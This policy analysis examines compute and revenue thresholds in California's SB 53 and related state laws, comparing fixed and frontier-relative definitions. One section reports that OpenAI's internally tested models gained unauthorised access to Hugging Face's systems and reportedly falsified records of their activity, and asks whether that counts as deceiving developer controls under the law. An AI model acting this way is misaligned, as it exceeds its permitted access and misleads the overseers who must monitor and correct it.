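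In July 2025, a California Assembly committee added the revenue test, with a threshold of $100 million, to avoid burdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly, 2025). Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only large developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Four invented companies show how the tests combine.

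| Company | Compute it used on its largest model | Group revenue in the previous year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software group with a small AI laboratory | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 billion | Not a frontier developer |
| Startup living on investors' money | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $60 million | Frontier developer |
| Growing AI company | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | $520 million | Large frontier developer |
| Company fine-tuning another's frontier model | 10^23 FLOP | $2 billion | Not a frontier developer |

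Because the $500 million line is fixed, revenue growth and inflation both bring more companies into the large category. A company with revenue of $50 million will reach the line in a little over three years if its revenue doubles annually, and in about two if it triples. Inflation has a much slower effect. The definition doesn't adjust for it, so at 3 percent a year the line's real value would fall to about $430 million in five years. Unlike training compute, revenue can fall, so a company can leave the category after a bad year. A company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028.

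The revenue test will probably exclude more developers as computing gets cheaper. At late-2026 rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $275 million, which few companies with modest revenue can afford unless investors pay. If hardware keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and rental prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost about $83 million after three years and $37 million after five. Many more small companies could then cross the compute threshold, and the revenue test would exempt them from most of the law's duties, however dangerous their models were. This would slow the growth in the regulator's workload even though the compute threshold is fixed.

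Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definitions as the California and New York laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For now, a developer that knows its status in one of these states knows it in the others. That will change if California revises its definitions after a yearly review and the other two states don't do the same.

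### What the yearly review can change

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, recommending whether and how to update the three definitions. The definitions are meant to ensure that frontier models are "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", frontier developers are themselves at the frontier, and large frontier developers are well resourced.

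California, like the EU, has therefore used a fixed number for a purpose that changes over time. The European Commission can change its number by delegated act, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to make it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue test, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

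The process is slow compared with the technology. The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026, and the official register entry for the review, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filed report. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If a bill based on the first review follows the same calendar, a new threshold will apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. Training runs that grow fivefold a year become about 13 times larger in that time.

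The section doesn't define the frontier, so it is also unclear which way the department should move the threshold. If the frontier means the largest training runs, 10^26 FLOP is about right for now, at a fifth of the largest known run, but will soon be too low. If it means the most capable models, 10^26 may already be too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art had taken less compute than that, including post-training. The department could reasonably recommend a lower threshold for that reason.

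It would be harder to use the review to cover models that are dangerous but no longer advanced. The review's stated purpose is to keep the law focused on the frontier, which gives the department little reason to pursue those models. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it leaves that problem to future legislation.

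### A relative threshold under California's criteria

The section gives each definition a purpose and lists what the department must consider when it recommends a change. The department must consider comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also consider how well a definition fits other laws, how simple it is to apply, whether developers can know in advance that it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does. The section doesn't rank these criteria, which apply to any definition the department might propose, including a relative one.

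A frontier-indexed rule could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would start at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold in the next year, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

This rule would fit badly with the laws of New York and Illinois. In its first year, California would cover a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP that the other two states wouldn't. A year later, New York and Illinois would cover a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but California wouldn't. The criterion gives special weight to federal law, because the department's recommendation must align with any federal definition as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a fixed figure, the department would need to explain why frontier development justified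 a different threshold. If Congress adopted a relative threshold, the criterion would favour the rule.

Before training starts, a developer can compare the number of operations it plans to use with 10^26. Under the relative rule, it also needs to know the size of the largest run, which may be a competitor's secret. That size can only grow, so a developer safely below the threshold when training starts will still be below it at the end. A developer slightly above the threshold can't tell whether it will remain covered, because someone else may finish a larger model in the meantime. It might prepare a safety framework that it turns out not to need, which is inconvenient but doesn't harm the public.

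The relative rule is also more complicated. Developers already have to add up the compute from several stages of training to compare a model with the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and the relative rule would require the same sum for the largest model. If that model's developer published only the pre-training compute, the relative threshold would be too low, and smaller developers who counted all their post-training compute would be covered by mistake.

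Outsiders would have the most trouble with verification. Estimates of a model's training compute are often wrong by a factor of 3. Checking a model against a fixed threshold takes one such estimate, while a relative threshold requires the ratio of two. If one estimate is three times too high and the other three times too low, the ratio is wrong by a factor of 9. If the errors are independent, the ratio is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7, so a model that seems to have used a twentieth of the compute of the largest training run could easily have used a quarter. Both kinds of threshold are hard to verify as long as developers keep their compute figures secret. Revenue is much easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

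All four criteria favour a fixed number at present, but the purpose of the definition favours one that moves. As a compromise, the law could set the formula and an agency could publish the resulting figure each January. Developers would then know the threshold for the whole year and would need to know only their own compute to apply it. The published figure would still fall behind between updates. If it started the year at a tenth of the largest training run and training runs grew fivefold, it would end the year at a fiftieth of the largest run. The agency would need the power to demand compute figures from the leading companies, or it would have to base the threshold on the same unreliable estimates as everyone else.

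### Why the Hugging Face incident was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident became the first prominent test of what SB 53 covers.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The San Francisco news site Mission Local, which reported the hearing, later obtained a statement from the office that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. "Threshold" alone could refer to training compute, but the later statement suggests that the office meant the kind of incident, because it addresses which events companies must report, not which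 models the law covers.

The text of the law supports that explanation. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nothing of the kind had happened. The fourth category requires no injury or damage, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

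1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation published in late August found that the models had falsified some records of their activity, so the case for deception is now stronger than it was at the hearing. On the second condition, the law's text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED went further than the text when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI's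 test was arguably not designed to elicit such behaviour. They considered the third condition the hardest to meet, because financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

So the definition of an incident is enough to explain the state's answer, though a court might read the definition differently. The compute threshold may also have kept the event from being reportable. The fourth category applies only to frontier models, and no published figure appears to show whether the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If they were trained with less, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even a much worse event.

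Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued on 4 December 2026 that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家. He acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so his statement isn't independent evidence about OpenAI's models. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

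Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would probably not have been enough to make the incident reportable. The models would very likely have counted as frontier models, but the event would still have had to fit one of the four categories. A relative threshold has the same limitation. A broader definition of an incident would not have helped if the models were below 10^26. To be sure of a report, the Legislature would have needed to change both the threshold and the definition.

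Even then, the public might have learned nothing from it, because SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law.

### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while still training or evaluating them. It would define such incidents as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against cyberattacks throughout development. The first two changes would cover the Hugging Face incident much more directly than the current wording does, if the models involved count as frontier models. OpenAI did not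 ask California to change the compute or revenue thresholds.

One objection is that such rules would protect OpenAI's lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks smaller competitors may be less able to absorb the cost, and OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused expensive delays. How far this is true depends on which of SB 53's definitions the new duties use. A startup with revenue below $500 million would be exempt if the duties applied only to large frontier developers, but would have to build the same monitoring as OpenAI if they applied to all frontier developers, as incident reporting does.

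Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and joining other lawmakers in calling for leading companies to slow AI development. He doesn't appear to have proposed a new compute threshold. His claim about SB 1047 depends on how large OpenAI's models were, because that bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53.

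Arnold and Llerena want the scope of a duty to depend on how burdensome it is. A short incident report takes little work, so they would require one for any event likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, including unexpected capabilities and security failures. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. They also want more information about models that companies use only internally, because these are often more capable than anything on the market. Since nobody can predict which events will matter most, they recommend giving an agency limited power to revise the rules. Under SB 53's yearly review, the department can't change anything itself, and the definition of an incident isn't among the three definitions it has to review.

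*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes the law as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave serious risks unaddressed. On this view, a threshold is too high if it keeps legislators from getting the evidence they need for their next decision. The report doesn't consider SB 53 final and says California must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

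The state has since gone further in its own recommendations. Newsom ordered a review of AI safety rules on 18 September, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, and the Government Operations Agency published the results two months later. This is most likely the recent state review that McCandlish cited in December. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main proposals:

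- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for containing their models.
- In an emergency, the state should be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.
- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

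The summary proposes no new compute threshold. Baseline standards for all AI companies would make the 10^26 line less important, because developers below it would also have duties. But "all AI companies" could include a two-person business that fine-tunes a small open-weight model, which could not afford independent testing at every stage. Legislators would presumably need some threshold to decide who owes more than the minimum. The summary also mentions two laws that Newsom has signed, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. If the Legislature let these auditors inspect confidential compute figures, it would ease the verification problem for both fixed and relative thresholds.

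Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes over. The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is also due in January.

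## The proposal to cover only models close to the largest training run

California's yearly review leaves officials and legislators to decide when to move the threshold and how far. A law could instead include a rule that moves the threshold automatically. Kumar and Manning study such a rule, which they call a frontier-connected threshold, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The rule covers a new model if the model's training compute is above that of the largest training run so far, or within a set factor of it.

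### How the line moves

A regulator would apply the rule in four steps:

1. At the start of a period, it establishes how much compute the largest training run to date used.
2. It divides that figure by the set factor, for example ten. The result is the threshold for the period.
3. During the period, the law covers every new model above the threshold, including any that breaks the record.
4. At the start of the next period, the regulator repeats the calculation with the latest record.

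Kumar and Manning give the factor in orders of magnitude and forecast how many new models would be covered each year at three widths. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The table adds where each threshold would lie today and after a run ten times larger.

| Width | Threshold now | Threshold after a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP | New models a year (median) |
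|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | about 7 |
| 1 order of magnitude (a factor of 10) | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | about 15 |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 32) | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | about 22 |

The threshold moves in jumps because it depends on a single model. At the start of 2025, the largest known run was probably that of Google's Gemini Ultra, for which Kumar and Manning use 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European one. In February, Grok 3 was released with about nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra. A regulator that updated the threshold every month would have raised it ninefold in March, while one that updated it every January would have left it at 5 × 10^24 until January 2026 and then raised it tenfold. Under yearly updates, a company with a model of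 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have had duties if it released the model in December 2025, but none if it waited until January.

The threshold would not have moved since Grok 4. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a run ten times larger than Grok 4's should follow after about 17 months, or around now. The next table shows how the threshold would affect some well-known models under a factor of ten. Epoch AI supplied most of the estimates, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

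| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Threshold at 5 × 10^25 | Threshold at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Above | On the line |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Below |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | On the line | Below |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Below | Below |

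Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether the developers of Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 would then lose their duties. Kumar and Manning count new models, so their figures fit a law that applies the threshold to each model once, when it is new. If the duties last as long as the model is in use, the regulator would oversee about 15 more models each year, and about 60 after four years, unless developers retire some. If the duties instead end when the threshold rises above the model, then at fivefold growth a model that equals the largest run when it appears would stay covered for 17 months, and a model just above the threshold would drop out almost at once. The average would be a little under nine months, so the law would cover about 11 models at any one time.

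### Why the count stays roughly level

In the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model, the yearly count is (1 / *s*) × ln(*M* / *T*). Under a frontier-connected threshold, the threshold *T* is always the largest model's compute *M* divided by the set factor *k*, so *M* cancels out:

new models a year = (1 / *s*) × ln *k*.

If the largest model's share *s* is 15 percent, this gives 8, 15 and 23 models for the three widths, close to the medians in the table. The world's training compute grows each year, but each model near the frontier needs proportionally more of it, so the number of these models stays about the same. Kumar and Manning's median for a factor of ten stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028. Over the same period, the simplified formula gives almost a quadrupling in the number of new models a year above 10^26 FLOP.

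The 90 percent intervals around these medians are wide, partly because the formula's result depends on the largest model's share of training compute. The middle width covers 23 models a year if that share is 10 percent, but only 8 if it is 30 percent. Kumar and Manning's check against the models of 2020 to 2023 tests relative thresholds better than fixed ones, because every year has a largest run and some models near it. But four years with a handful of models each is too little data to distinguish a correct method from one whose estimates are 50 percent too high.

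The figure of 15 may be too high. Epoch AI found that in a typical year since 2010 only three notable models used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The number has tended to grow by 11 percent a year, which puts it at six or seven in 2025 and 11 in 2030. At that rate, the regulator's work would double only every six or seven years. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, however, 56 models come within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, because many more developers can afford to keep up. A stable count therefore depends on training compute staying as concentrated as it has been.

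Training compute could become less concentrated if the leading developers stopped building larger models. Suppose the largest run stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a year while the compute used for all training grows 2.5-fold. The largest model's share falls from 15 to 6 percent, and the formula gives 38 new models a year instead of 15. A frontier-connected threshold stays fixed when the largest run stops growing, and other developers then catch up with it.

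The number of new models covered also depends on how often the regulator updates the threshold. If it does so only each January and the largest run grows fivefold over the year, the threshold falls from a tenth to a fiftieth of the largest run by December, and the formula gives about 21 new models for the year. More frequent updates bring the number back towards 15 but give developers less notice.

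### Ranks, schedules and time lags

A law could cover a set number of models instead of those within a set distance of the largest. Epoch AI's "frontier model" label works this way. In September 2025 it applied to models in the top ten at release, but by October 2026 Epoch AI had narrowed it to the top five. The steady-state arithmetic used above suggests that the tenth-largest model would be about a factor of nine below the largest, and the fifth-largest about a factor of five. About 15 models a year would enter the top ten and about 10 would enter the top five, so halving the number of places would cut the number of newly covered models by only about a third.

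A rule based on rank limits the number of covered models even if many developers catch up with the leader, but the limit is unrelated to what the models can do. If twelve companies train almost equally large models, a top-ten rule exempts two of them for no good reason. A company that trains several large models can also push its rivals' models out of the top ten, which exempts them from the law. To apply the rule, the regulator has to know the compute of ten models, whereas a rule based on distance from the largest training run requires only that run's compute. Epoch AI can change its label at any time because no one's legal duties depend on it.

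A schedule of threshold increases requires no information about other companies' models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 FLOP threshold as meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A legislature could write the increases into the law, much as the American export rule did for chips. If the threshold started at 10^26 today and quadrupled every year, it would reach 6.4 × 10^27 after three years. If the largest training run grew fivefold a year, it would by then be about ten times the threshold, up from five times today. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, it would be barely above the threshold after three years. After four years it would be below the threshold, and the law would cover no new models.

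Other definitions measure distance from the frontier in time and capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models in September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in the autumn of 2026. These figures suggest that a model would need to score about 160 to meet the definition.

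*Frontier AI Auditing* quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies. A model is at the frontier if it outperforms all other models that companies have widely deployed for at least 12 months. A secret model doesn't affect this standard, however large it is, and a new best model raises it only after a year of wide deployment. By contrast, a threshold based on the compute of the largest training run can rise before anyone has learned what the new largest model does.

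Both definitions also cover efficient models that would be missed by a rule based on how close a model's training compute is to that of the largest run. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that reinforcement learning and the compute used to run a model have become more important relative to pre-training. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that some of the most capable ones could fall below even a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. But under these definitions, a developer can't be sure of its status until it has trained the model and someone has tested it.

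### Earlier versions of the idea

Before any compute threshold became law, researchers had proposed definitions that would change over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, calls frontier AI a dynamic category, but its main definition depends on danger rather than on how a model ranks against others. It defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could plausibly have capabilities dangerous enough to cause severe harm. This definition is difficult to apply because, before the developer had trained a model, a regulator would have to judge whether the model met it.

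Some of the co-authors therefore preferred to define the frontier as development that aims at new and broad capabilities. One way to apply this definition would be to cover models trained with more compute than any system already deployed, which is a frontier-connected threshold with a factor of one. On published estimates, it would have covered perhaps only four models between March 2023 and July 2025: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 would not have qualified.

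An appendix to the paper discusses two other moving thresholds. The first starts at a fixed figure such as 10^26 FLOP and falls by a formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as laws adjust sums of money for inflation. It is meant to keep covering the same capabilities as training methods improve. The second covers only new models expected to outperform the best model that tests have shown to lack dangerous capabilities.

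*Frontier AI Regulation* doesn't settle on any of these definitions. It says the safety-based line would be hard to apply, because a new model might use less compute than the safe one but have a better algorithm or better data. The regulator would have to tell trivial differences from important ones using information that developers want to keep secret. Such differences also matter under a threshold based purely on compute, but that threshold doesn't require anyone to examine them.

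In 2024, Heim and Koessler described the simplest relative thresholds, which are set either at the compute used to train the largest model or an order of magnitude below it. They presented these as options and added that regulators should be able to change even a threshold that moves automatically, since regulators may learn more about which models are risky. They thought regulators should check every couple of months whether a fixed threshold needed an update.

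Sara Hooker went further the same year. She proposed that regulators concentrate on the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures. She would rank different kinds of models separately, such as biological and general-purpose ones. Her proposal therefore differs from Kumar and Manning's in both what it measures and how it sets the threshold. Under her proposal, regulators would always have some existing models to examine each year, which would help new safety institutes gain experience. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that accompanied her essay, likewise recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops AI models commercially and so has an interest in which models the rules cover.

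The number of models a percentile threshold covers depends on the size of the pool. Epoch AI's extrapolations give 88 notable models for 2025 and 155 for 2030, so the top 5 to 10 percent would be 4 to 9 models in 2025 and 8 to 16 in 2030. If the pool were instead the 324 or more models above 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025, the same percentages would cover 16 to 32 models. To establish the pool, a law would have to define who must report a model, and that definition would need its own threshold.

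Hooker's case rests partly on how other laws work. She argues that fixed limits suit quantities whose distribution is stable, such as birth weight, but that the training compute of AI models is skewed and changes quickly. One threshold that moves is the European Union's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median income. But the limit on drivers' blood alcohol, which she gives as a successful example, suggests a different reason for fixing a threshold. Governments keep it fixed because a given amount of alcohol impairs a driver just as much when other people drink more. A poverty line can move with the median because being poor is partly a matter of having less than other people. Whether AI is more like drunk driving or poverty depends on why a model is dangerous, which can't be determined from the distribution of training compute.

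### Does a model become safer when a larger one appears?

If a model's danger depends on what it can do, it does not become less dangerous when another company finishes a larger training run. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so afterward, and its developer has the same reasons to protect it against theft and watch for misuse. On this view, a threshold that rises with the frontier exempts models from the law when they are no less dangerous than before.

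A recent test supports this for one kind of harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled experiment, for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 was not one of the leading models. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. The attacks would have worked just as well if the leading models had been much further ahead.

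Improving methods strengthen the argument. If the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, it is now 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that each year training runs grow fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3, which is a conservative estimate. A new model just below next year's threshold will then be about as capable as one trained with 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP by today's methods, which is more compute than any known model has used. After three years, a model just below the threshold will match one trained today with 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, over 300 times the compute of Grok 4. Growth may well be slower, but the number of covered models will still stay level because the law exempts increasingly capable ones.

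Those exempt models could also attract misuse. If the law requires safeguards only for the stronger models, a weaker one may be more useful to an attacker. This would undercut the assumption behind the American export rule that an attacker has little use for a weaker model when a stronger one is available.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the absolute view and therefore proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. It would use capability tests to set the threshold but not to decide which models are covered, since tests can't reveal every risk. Such a threshold falls as methods improve, so it covers more and more developers, many of them small.

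The case for a relative threshold is that regulators mostly cover models because they might be dangerous, without knowing that they are. Models that can do things no earlier model could are the most likely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore consider models above the current frontier the most important to include. They expect a precautionary threshold to rise as people learn what existing models can and can't do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same argument and suggests a threshold above the compute of GPT-4 and below what people then expected of GPT-5, so that developers would have to test the next generation for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

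That example weakens the case for a threshold based on the largest run, because GPT-5 turned out to have used less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer later reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although its developer had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. New capabilities may still appear first in the newest leading models, but those are not always the largest. This evidence favours a threshold based on capability, like the Frontier Model Forum's, over one based on compute.

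The argument from ignorance also depends on somebody having tested the older models and found them harmless. A frontier-connected threshold moves by the same amount whether or not anyone has tested them, and even if the tests found something alarming. Testing one model also doesn't clear every later model of the same size, because a new developer may use different data and better methods. The safety-based threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation* fits the argument much better, because it rises only when there is evidence that it should, and would have stopped rising at the first model that failed.

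A second reason to favour a moving line is that society can adapt. Companies repair the flaws that a model finds, banks learn to recognise new kinds of fraud, and defenders use AI themselves, so a given capability becomes less dangerous over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* and Heim and Koessler both cite such adaptation as one reason to change which models a law covers.

In the Firefox experiment, GLM 5.3 studied repairs that the browser's developers had already made but that had not yet reached users. An attack built from a repair stops working once people install the repair, so faster updates would remove much of the danger without any change to the model. There is also weak evidence that defences held up for a while. In October, Stewart (2026) pointed in *The Epoch Brief* to Epoch AI data whose headline finding was that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5.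 The evidence is weak because attackers take time to adopt new tools, and a flat total early on can't show what happened afterwards.

More importantly, adaptation justifies a threshold tied to the largest training run only if defences improve as fast as the threshold rises. In the calculation above, the capability of the best exempt model grows each year as much as it would from a 15-fold increase in compute. Nothing in the evidence suggests that defences keep that pace everywhere. Software companies can release a fix in days, but hospitals may run old systems for years, and a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. The threshold rises at the same rate for all these defences.

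The relative view is most convincing for duties meant to find out what a model can do. A regulator with staff to examine 15 new models a year will usually learn more from the newest leading ones than from the fortieth model of GPT-4's size. The absolute view is more convincing for duties that protect people from known abilities, such as securing a model's weights or reporting a serious incident, because a dangerous model still needs guarding after another company finishes a larger one.

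## Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure and the difficulty of measuring the frontier

A relative threshold works only if someone can establish where the frontier is. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used for the company's Claude models. According to the post, most of those released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP, often considerably less, and some of these advanced the frontier of capability. backslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training. IT之家 adds that McCandlish expected the disclosure to put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue was too important for continued secrecy.

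The statement sets an upper limit for an unnamed group of models. It gives no total for any of them and doesn't say which Claude models took more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could all be above that figure, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He guessed that the models below it included Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. Opus 5 would matter most if it was below the figure, because Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked it first in the world in August.

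McCandlish also didn't explain how Anthropic counts training compute. Suppose a Claude model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and post-training, and Anthropic used another 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data for it. The model is below 10^26 if only the training runs count. The EU's guidelines also count the compute used to generate the data, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

### A line that could miss the most capable model

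Even without exact totals, the disclosure is a serious problem for a threshold tied to the largest training run. Grok 4's run is still the largest known, so the narrowest version of Kumar and Manning's proposal would set the threshold at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That would exclude every Claude model McCandlish described, including those that advanced the frontier, but would still cover Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

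A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would cover a leading Claude model if it was trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP but not if it was trained with 4 × 10^25. The threshold would also soon exceed both figures if the largest runs started growing again. At fivefold growth a year, it would pass 10^26 FLOP after about five months.

Anthropic expects the gap between compute and capability to persist. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on the same day as McCandlish's post. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research. The developer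 would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and generating data.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since it wants a lower fixed threshold. But McCandlish expects such a threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

OpenAI's models had shown the same pattern a year earlier, when GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training achieved as much as spending $200 million and $2 million had before. Most of the best models released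 in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest run grew about 25-fold. Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger runs, but Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this had only partly happened by the end of 2026, at least at one leading company.

### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

When a developer publishes neither the size of its model nor the hardware it used, outsiders may have to estimate training compute from cost alone. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI concluded from the cost that training had taken between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

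When it has no such clue, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the new model's score, and takes the median. The average error is a factor of 2.2, but the 90 percent interval extends to a factor of 5. If a regulator estimated the largest run this way and the true figure was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its estimate could be anywhere from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then fall between 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^26.

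The method also assumes that a model with high scores took a lot of compute, so it can't identify a model that achieved them with little. Epoch AI doesn't use it for reasoning models, which do extra computation while working out an answer, and the leading models are now reasoning models.

Nesov's estimates show how much outsiders depend on brief statements from developers. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an earlier post by Nesov, suggested about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov put Fable 5 at perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP and cut an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models by about three quarters. If some model had taken 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would already exclude every Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

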